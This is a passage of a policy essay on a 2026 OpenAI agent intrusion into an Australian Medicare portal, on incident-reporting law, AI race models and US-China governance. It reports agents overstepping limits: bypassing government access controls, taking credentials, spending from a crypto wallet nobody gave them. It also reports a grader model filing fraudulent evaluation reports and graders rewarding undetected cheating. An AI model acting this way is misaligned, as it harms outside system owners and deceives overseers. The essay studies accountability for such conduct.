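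The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's models also obtained configuration data and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and survey statistics from Victoria's health department. It is unclear whether outsiders were allowed to see the survey statistics. The models failed to get past the access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the data they downloaded there appears to have been public.

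OpenAI discovered all this in mid-August, while reviewing older training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

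OpenAI's explanation covers only the 29 days. The company wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, but it concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

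The account was still incomplete after the extra month. In the five-paragraph email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. On 28 September, the company listed credentials among the things its model had retrieved. It may have discovered this in the meantime, but for 18 days an agency that trusted the email had less reason to change its passwords.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after speaking to Sam Altman. He called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to the transcript in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). He also objected that OpenAI had written to a public mailbox. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor" and said the system itself had not been compromised, according to Xinhua's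 *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Marles's claim that the system was not compromised is hard to reconcile with the list of files and credentials that OpenAI published four days later.

Australia also lost time. Services Australia checked the mailbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to *Guardian* reporting that Bot Mutiny summarises. Marles had met Altman earlier that month and said that Altman did not mention the breach.

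### Who had to be told

Several laws already require AI developers or victims of cyber incidents to report to an authority. They differ in what triggers a report, and none of the laws below clearly covered this breach.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Must the developer tell a foreign victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or theft of its parameters; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
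| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
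| EU code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily | The same incidents, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | The same bodies | No |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Unauthorised access to personal information, or its disclosure or loss, if serious harm is likely | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | The privacy regulator and the people affected | No; the organisation that holds the information reports |
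| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | A cyber incident that affects critical infrastructure | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 hours | The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency | No; the body responsible for the infrastructure reports |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and can cover a model that a company uses only internally. But it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Taking health statistics falls far below that threshold. The clause on deception does not fit either, because the agent bypassed the Australian government's controls, not OpenAI's.

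New York's legislature passed a broader definition in 2025. It would have covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. The Medicare breach would arguably have met that test. The state later replaced the definition with one close to California's.

The five-day rule in the European code looks like the best fit, since it covers cyberattacks and OpenAI has signed the code. It may not apply, though, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release this one. A lawyer could argue that it does apply, since signatories are expected to track incidents throughout a model's life. Even then, the report would have gone to Brussels. The Act separately requires reports on incidents involving high-risk systems, but those go to authorities in the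 member state where the incident occurred, which would not help Canberra either.

The two Australian laws put the duty to report on the victim. Services Australia could not report a breach it had not noticed, and the Privacy Act would not have applied if the agent reached no personal information. Another Australian law, the Cyber Security Act 2024, requires businesses to report ransom payments, but nobody demanded a ransom.

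A report to California would not necessarily have reached Australia either. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The act lets the emergency office pass them to the governor, the legislature, and federal and state agencies, but has no provision for notifying a foreign government when an agent has entered its computers.

A simple rule would have worked. A developer that learns its agent has entered someone else's system without permission must tell the system's owner and the national cyber agency within, say, three days, and correct the report as it learns more. If the three days had started on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August. The main objection is that agencies would receive many reports of trivial or mistaken incidents. A short form could limit the burden, and an agency can disregard a trivial report more easily than it can discover an intrusion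 itself. Each country would also need a contact point that someone monitors around the clock.

Such a deadline would have shortened only the 29 days, and it might discourage companies from reviewing their agents' runs, because the deadline never starts for a company that never reviews them. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a monitoring duty. Few operators are likely to monitor their agents better unless required to. Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold Security, warned that if a leading laboratory cannot see its own agent entering an outside system, organisations without dedicated monitoring should assume that they can't either (Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

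### What OpenAI has chosen to publish

Without a clear duty to report, the public depends on what companies decide to disclose. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI set up a public page for cases of agents misbehaving. It disclosed six incidents on 16 September, while introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October. Most were from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

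The Medicare breach resembles several of these cases. In one from June, which OpenAI rated "critical", an internal model doing a research task got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included several doubts about whether this was ethical. In the other critical case of the four OpenAI added that week, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. On 26 June a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

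These reports contain information that none of the laws in the table would have made public. In the hospital case, an automated grader, an AI model that scores other models' work, did not consistently flag the misconduct and marked some of the resulting answers correct. Training can reinforce whatever the grader rewards, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspects that earlier rewards for undetected cheating contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. In the case from 6 October, the misbehaving model was itself a grader and tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. OpenAI also lists its remedies, including blocking live internet access during training and evaluation and monitoring all of that traffic for misalignment.

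The count of 19 is much less informative. According to documents tabled in Canberra, OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and outsiders cannot tell how many incidents it missed or judged too minor to publish. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the review goes back to November 2025, so anything earlier may stay unknown. The count is also a poor basis for comparing OpenAI with its competitors, because a company that searches harder will find more. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any within days, but Australia has no obvious way to check this.

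OpenAI also decides what to leave out. It did not name the government website in the hospital case, and it did not immediately answer when *Fortune* asked which one it was. There may be a good reason, such as giving the site time to repair a flaw. In the Medicare case, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. But citizens can't ask their government what went wrong if they don't know the website belonged to it.

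An incident on a German wiki is more damaging to the case for voluntary disclosure. A swarm of OpenAI's agents took over the site earlier in 2026, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. A disclosure page can be accurate but omit the incidents most awkward for the company, and readers learn of the omission only if someone reveals it.

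### Reaching a company abroad

Albanese said the government would take urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. The law firm Sparke Helmore discusses intrusions by AI models under both criminal and privacy law, but criminal law is more likely to apply here because no personal information was involved. Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, and the maximum penalty is two years in prison. It can apply to someone acting from abroad if the result occurs in Australia.

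Proving the offence would be difficult. A prosecutor has to show that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked a question about published statistics, and Marles himself said the agent's conduct "was unintended", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The code allows a court to attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose culture tolerated an offence, and a prosecutor could point out that an OpenAI team had noticed agents' forbidden internet access in late May. That suggests carelessness, but it falls well short of showing that anyone knew an agent would enter a government portal. There may therefore be no one person who both carried out the conduct and had the intention the law requires, which is Matthias's responsibility gap in a criminal court.

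Even with a good case, a government has limited power over people and assets in another country. Altman declined to appear before the Australian inquiry and sent Kwon instead. Earlier disputes suggest that the government's power over a foreign company depends largely on whether the company does business in Australia. In 2021 the privacy regulator ordered Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. In 2024 the regulator announced it would take no further action. Meta, which earns a lot of money in Australia, agreed the same year to a A$50 million payment programme to settle the regulator's case over the Cambridge Analytica affair.

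OpenAI is closer to Meta's position, since it sells in Australia and wants to expand there. The parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence tried to use this as leverage. In early advice on 12 October, it recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. These experts could report what a company would prefer not to publish, and unlike METR's investigators at OpenAI, they would not need an invitation. But Australia cannot send them into an office in San Francisco unless the company agrees or the United States requires it.

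Australia has mostly investigated and planned so far. It closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, and a taskforce led by the prime minister's department reviewed the response. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Under them, officials would consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but the recommendations create no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Kwon had already said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. A company that wanted a weak rule might say the same, so the details of the rule will matter more than OpenAI's endorsement.

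The committee published its final report on 24 November. It made more than 40 recommendations and proposed a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It supported training advanced models in Australia but wanted conditions on the companies that do it (Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). Recommendation 22 concerns holding people and companies accountable for the tasks AI agents carry out.

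That principle would be simple to apply to the Medicare breach, where one company had every role. It is harder to apply to a Melbourne accounting firm whose agent, running on an American model, enters a client's system by mistake. The firm is the operator, and an Australian regulator could easily reach it, but the developer that could correct the model is abroad. Unless the legislation imposes duties on developers and provides a way to enforce them, the firm may be held responsible for the developer's part as well as its own.

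The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The best way to enforce it is probably the one the committee chose, making access to Australian customers and data centres depend on prompt reporting. A company that values the market will usually comply. But the government also wants these companies to invest and, as Pearlman notes, is keen for them to do research and development in Australia. If Australia sets conditions that other countries do not, a developer can build its next data centre elsewhere, and its agents can still reach Australian websites from there.

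## The argument that rivalry between states weakens accountability

The United States and China have their own reason to hesitate over strict rules, which is that companies held to them might fall behind the other country's. This worry leads to an argument that states competing over AI will let their own companies get away with more:

1. Each state puts a high value on being ahead in AI, for military as well as economic reasons.
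2. Holding developers and operators to account costs speed or secrecy. An investigation can delay a release, and evidence given to outsiders can reach competitors.
3. Neither state can verify that its rival's companies bear the same cost. Anyone can read a foreign law, but not see whether officials enforce it inside a laboratory.
4. Each state therefore demands less of its own companies than it would if it had no rival.

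### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns similar reasoning into a mathematical model in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety precautions $s$ from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

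A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team's AI works, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution, so $\mu$ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.) In equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own precautions, every team chooses

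$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\mu}{en} & \text{if } \mu < en,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With two teams, an enmity of 0.8 and $\mu = 1.2$, this gives

$$s = \frac{1.2}{0.8 \times 2} = 0.75,$$

so there is a 25% chance of disaster.

The teams are not more careful because each can gain by cutting its precautions. Suppose both start with complete precautions. If one cuts its precautions by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.2, or about 0.0083. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.0067. It loses only 0.005 from the added risk, because it runs that risk only if it wins, and its chance of winning is one in two. It therefore makes the cut, and so does the other team. As precautions fall, winning is worth less. When precautions reach 0.75, the gain from a further cut of 0.01 is 0.005, which equals the loss from the added risk.

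Each team's expected payoff is then 0.45. It would have been 0.6 if both had kept every precaution. Both would benefit from an agreement to be careful, provided each could check that the other was complying.

The paper's formulas also show how the risk changes with the circumstances:

| Situation | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.8, nobody knows any team's capability | 25% |
| The same, but enmity falls to 0.6 | 0% |
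| The same, but enmity rises to 1 | 40% |
| The same, but a third team joins | 50% |
| The same, but each team knows its own capability | 56% |
| The same, but every team knows every team's capability | 52% |

More enmity between teams never makes this race safer. Adding teams doesn't either, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and adding teams lowers the danger because a weak team is less likely to win.

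Knowledge of capability is harmful in this model because it gives some teams a reason to take more risk. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. With the numbers above, a leader takes precautions of only 0.25 when its advantage is 0.2, and full precautions when its advantage is at least 0.8. The risk is never lower than when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

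The harmful knowledge here is about rivals' progress, so this is not an argument against all transparency. The teams never see each other's precautions, and an agreement would need proof that a rival was taking them. An audit of how a company controls its agents would mostly provide that kind of proof. Incident reports can reveal both progress and precautions. When OpenAI explained July's intrusion at Hugging Face, it also told its competitors that an unreleased model could help break into another company's servers.

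### Luck, and accidents before anyone has won

In real research the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and made the competitors two states. If $k_i$ is state $i$'s capability minus its precautions, its chance of beating state $j$ is

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i) + \exp(m k_j)}.$$

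The number $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the race. An advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 62% chance of winning if $m$ is 5, and a 99% chance if $m$ is 50. A state gains more by dropping a precaution when the race is more decisive, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's progress. States with this knowledge may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to rush, or that they are close and take fewer precautions. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when $m$ was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

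Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the benefit of openness with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States therefore built missiles as fast as it could, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four.

It isn't clear how decisive a lead in the AI race would be. Companies have often overtaken one another within months, which suggests that a small lead isn't worth much. But if AI soon does most of the work of building its successors, a small lead might grow quickly, which would make the race more dangerous.

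Armstrong and colleagues assumed that only the winner could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk. This change matters more for agents than the previous one, because any developer's agent can break into a server today, whether or not that developer goes on to win the race. If both teams' precautions count equally in the two-team example with no luck involved, equilibrium precautions fall from 0.75 to 0.45 and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 55%. Each state now gets less of the benefit of its own care and depends more on its rival's.

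The model also allows for different kinds of government. If democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, a democracy takes fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy, because it is responding to a rival that takes fewer itself.

A larger lead can make a race between strongly hostile states more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of work by Stafford. In a related paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or if the two states are only moderately hostile.

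These models show that the race argument is coherent and which assumptions it needs, but they are not evidence that governments behave this way. They also concern a disaster that hurts everyone equally, whereas the agent incidents of 2026 did limited damage, mostly to outsiders. A developer whose agent enters an Australian health portal therefore has a much weaker selfish reason to be careful than a developer in the models.

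### Rivalry as the cause, or winning as the remedy

One view is that rivalry, and even talk of it, weakens accountability. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who made a similar complaint in September 2026. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention, while safety, governance and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". Xin also objected to using AI governance to lock in one country's technological advantage.

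The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and the experts in it applied the argument only to the United States. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said that China was developing its technology and its governance in parallel. But if fear of falling behind weakens rules in the United States, it should weaken them in China too. A commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, comes closer to admitting this. It criticises American talk of "winning the AI race" but concedes that no major power wants to fall behind.

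Many American officials accept there is an AI race and conclude that their country has to win it. The main reason, given in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, President Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but warned that losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

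Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a fuller case for staying ahead. It argues that authoritarian governments could soon use AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power, and that the time to set the conditions of the competition is limited. On this view, weakening accountability at home for a few years may protect it in the long run, because a Chinese victory would leave Americans with no say over how the most powerful systems behave. To stay ahead, Anthropic favors limiting China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them, as Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on its behalf. Such limits could preserve the lead without relaxing any duty on American developers.

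The case for winning first depends partly on what China would do if the United States slowed down. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?*, reported in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the claim that China would race on regardless "complete BS". Both could be right, since Beijing might refuse to slow down alone but agree to if the United States did too.

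If a government postpones accountability until it has won the AI race, the delay also has no obvious end date. The government would need some way to tell that it had won, and a lead in AI may last only until the next release.

### Reasons that do not depend on the rival

In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States has a national security interest in cooperating on AI safety even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow its own development. They accept that the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma over speed, because each fears that slowing down would help the other.

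Their reason is that an incident caused by an AI agent can spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains before anyone contains it. China faces the same danger. An American agent that damages a widely used software library could harm American hospitals and banks, so controlling that agent would be worthwhile even if China didn't control its own.

Some evidence suggests that both governments see this. American officials seem to have opened a dialogue with China on guardrails partly because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. A column in the Jewish World Review cites research by Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, showing that official concern there has moved from what AI systems say to what they do. Monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced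 AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

A state's self-interest supports some kinds of accountability better than others. A state has good reason to find out what its companies' agents are doing and to be able to stop them, but less reason to make those companies compensate foreigners or publish their failures. The University of Technology Sydney article concedes part of this, noting that a company that reports a failure helps everyone else but hurts itself, and may show attackers where it is weak.

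### How much of a lead to spend

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has tried to combine the case for caution with the case for staying ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. He points to AI's increasing role in speeding up its own development and to July's intrusion at Hugging Face, which he says showed what a swarm of misaligned agents will attempt. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

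The plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

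According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead were eight months, and thorough outside investigations delayed each new model by two months, with the delays adding up, the lead would be gone after four models. Any further delay would need China's agreement. Amodei wants any such agreement to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic.

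Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei never explains what the lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers. A slightly better model does not by itself give a country military domination, because somebody still has to build the drones and supply the troops. This criticism weakens the budget as a practical rule, because if nobody agrees how long the lead is, anyone who dislikes a safety requirement can claim the lead is already used up.

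Bauschard also sees a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet assumes that Chinese AI would remain under the Chinese state's control. If the warning is right, a government that is ahead but cannot control its agents has gained less than it thinks. An overwhelming American lead might also be dangerous in itself, since China's leaders could act against Taiwan or American interests before the lead became permanent.

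Others think the budget is too generous. The Patriot Post objects that the United States would have to hold back before it could know whether China would do the same. It adds that China can smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or steal models in the meantime. This is the verification problem from the race argument, and Amodei's proposal reduces it only by limiting how much the United States could lose.

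Amodei's first step can be taken without China. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, recounts that Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators immediately and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same within hours. Two of the companies with most to lose from a Chinese lead evidently thought they could accept this form of accountability without any Chinese equivalent.

They may have thought so because it will not constrain them much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent work inside banks because the government requires it, and that they can threaten large fines. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited.

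### What accountability costs

The disagreement turns largely on the second step of the race argument, that accountability costs speed or secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues built this into their model by making each unit of precaution cost one unit of score. They did not vary that cost, but it is easy to do. If a unit of precaution costs $q$ units of score, the same calculation gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{q\,e\,n},$$

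up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team example, precautions are 0.75 when $q$ is 1. Once $q$ falls to 0.75 or less, both teams take every precaution, although they are as hostile as before and still cannot check on each other. With three teams and the highest enmity, the cost has to fall to 0.4. If it is close to zero, even a bitter race gives nobody a reason to skip the precaution.

The costs of actual accountability measures vary enormously:

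| Measure | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and signing every tool call | Milliseconds per call | Very little, if outsiders hold only a hash of the log |
| Telling a victim that an agent entered its system | Some staff time | Usually small, though the report may reveal a new ability |
| Letting outside investigators read transcripts | Staff time, perhaps for weeks | Moderate, because transcripts can reveal how a model reasons |
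| Publishing how a company trained a model | Little | High |
| Liability for harm | Depends on how far it makes companies delay or withdraw products | Courts may order disclosure |
| Delaying release until an investigation ends | Weeks or months | None by itself |

Recording tool calls is the clearest example of a measure that adds little delay. In its developers' test, the gateway Aegis typically added about eight milliseconds to a call, which could not cause any government to lose a technological race. A government might fall behind, however, if a release were delayed for three months or if a training method were published that a rival could copy.

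The race argument seems to apply mainly to liability, disclosure of secrets and delayed release, and hardly at all to record-keeping. This is an inference from the models and the likely costs. None of the works discussed here tested it, and there are at least two reasons to qualify it.

A company that fears liability may prefer not to keep logs, because a log proving that it ignored a warning could be used against it in court. A full set of transcripts is also a target for foreign spies. A state that wanted records kept without imposing more burdensome measures could require companies to keep sealed logs and open them only after serious incidents. This would preserve the evidence, but whether anyone was held responsible for the harm would depend on who could order the logs opened.

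Liability may cost a country less than it costs a company. If an American AI agent destroys an American firm's database, the country has lost the database whether or not the developer pays for it. Liability moves the loss from the victim to the developer, and it slows the country down only if developers respond by holding back useful products. When the victim is abroad, however, the compensation leaves the country. A government preoccupied with its lead therefore has more reason to protect its companies from foreign claims than from domestic ones, which puts victims like Services Australia at a disadvantage.

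### Neglect without a rival state

The competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model are development teams, not states, and they could all be in the same country. If two American companies each value winning and neither can see how careful the other is, they will cut precautions even if nobody in China is building AI.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of competing firms, reaches a similar result. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot monitor one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each continues, hoping the others will give up first.

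Karpf blames a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for a slower pace. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that recruits know and care about, but it is less likely to work for the format of an audit log.

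Much neglect occurs without a race of any kind. An office that is not competing to build powerful AI may still run an agent without keeping records, because this saves a little money and effort, and much of the harm falls on other people if something goes wrong. These incentives explain why operators skip even very easy and inexpensive measures, which the race models do not explain.

Rivalry between states matters more for the remedy. When domestic competition causes the neglect, a national law can fix it by binding every company equally, so that none loses ground by complying. This works less well when foreign competitors may escape the law. A country can, however, apply the same duties to any company that sells there, as the European Union does with its rules on defective products. Companies bound by the law would still be at a disadvantage in other countries' markets, in military work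 and in research that is never sold.

A company that dislikes a law for commercial reasons can cite China as the reason to reject it. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He may well be right about some delays, but Meta would also profit from fewer of them. Legislators can test such a warning by asking how many days a particular duty would delay a release and what it would reveal to a rival.

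## What the United States and China have done about accountability while competing

If rivalry weakens accountability, the US and Chinese governments should each have demanded less of their AI companies than they otherwise would have, and officials should have named the other country as a reason. Several decisions in 2025 and 2026 fit this description. Others imposed new demands, including one that took two of the world's strongest models off the market.

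Most of the new demands made companies answerable to the state, not to the people they harm. If a developer lets government experts test a model in secret, officials learn something about the model, but the customers whose data appeared in the office email still can't see the results, obtain a log or claim compensation.

### Washington against the states

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the administration's reasoning was that excessive rules slow innovation.

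That left the states as the main source of American rules on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China catch up. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The ban would probably have blocked two California laws, AB 316 on the autonomy defence and SB 53 on incident reports, without replacing them with any federal duty.

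In December 2025 Trump tried again with an executive order. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The order's stated reason is that the United States is in a race with adversaries, and its companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and both California laws remain in force.

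Industry lobbying explains these attempts about as well as rivalry with China does. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to shield developers from state laws. Companies would want this even without a Chinese competitor, because complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive. OpenAI's request also cited China, so it is hard to tell from such documents whether the race was the motive or just a persuasive argument. The Senate vote suggests that the argument is less persuasive than the people using it hope, since senators had been hearing about China for years and all but one still voted to let the states keep their laws.

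### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

The administration took more interest in the strongest models in the spring of 2026, after reports that they could find and exploit security flaws at scale. Trump called off the signing of an order on the subject on 21 May, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that he was concerned the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. He signed a similar order on 2 June.

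Under that order, federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The order also cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. The order's stated reason is that advanced AI strengthens the country but brings "new national security considerations" (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)).

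Trump cited competitiveness in opposing the May draft, and national security was the reason for having an order at all. The order covers one important question about agents, whether the model inside an agent can break into other people's systems. It has no provision for operators to keep an audit record or for developers to report incidents to anyone. It also fits internal use poorly, because its 30-day period is counted back from a release date, and a model that a company runs only for its own research has none.

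Ten days after the signing, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from the market, Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to do this, and the models returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

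On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organisations. It added that this should not become the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the action against Anthropic to security fears and argues that the voluntary order had in practice created a mandatory pre-approval system.

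These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that a government in a race goes easier on its own companies. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that they could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory, the outcome that officials focused on the race would be expected to avoid. Rivalry might still have contributed, since a ban on foreign users keeps a capable hacking tool away from other states. But the ban only restricted who could have the models, and didn't require anyone to record what agents built on them did or to take responsibility for it.

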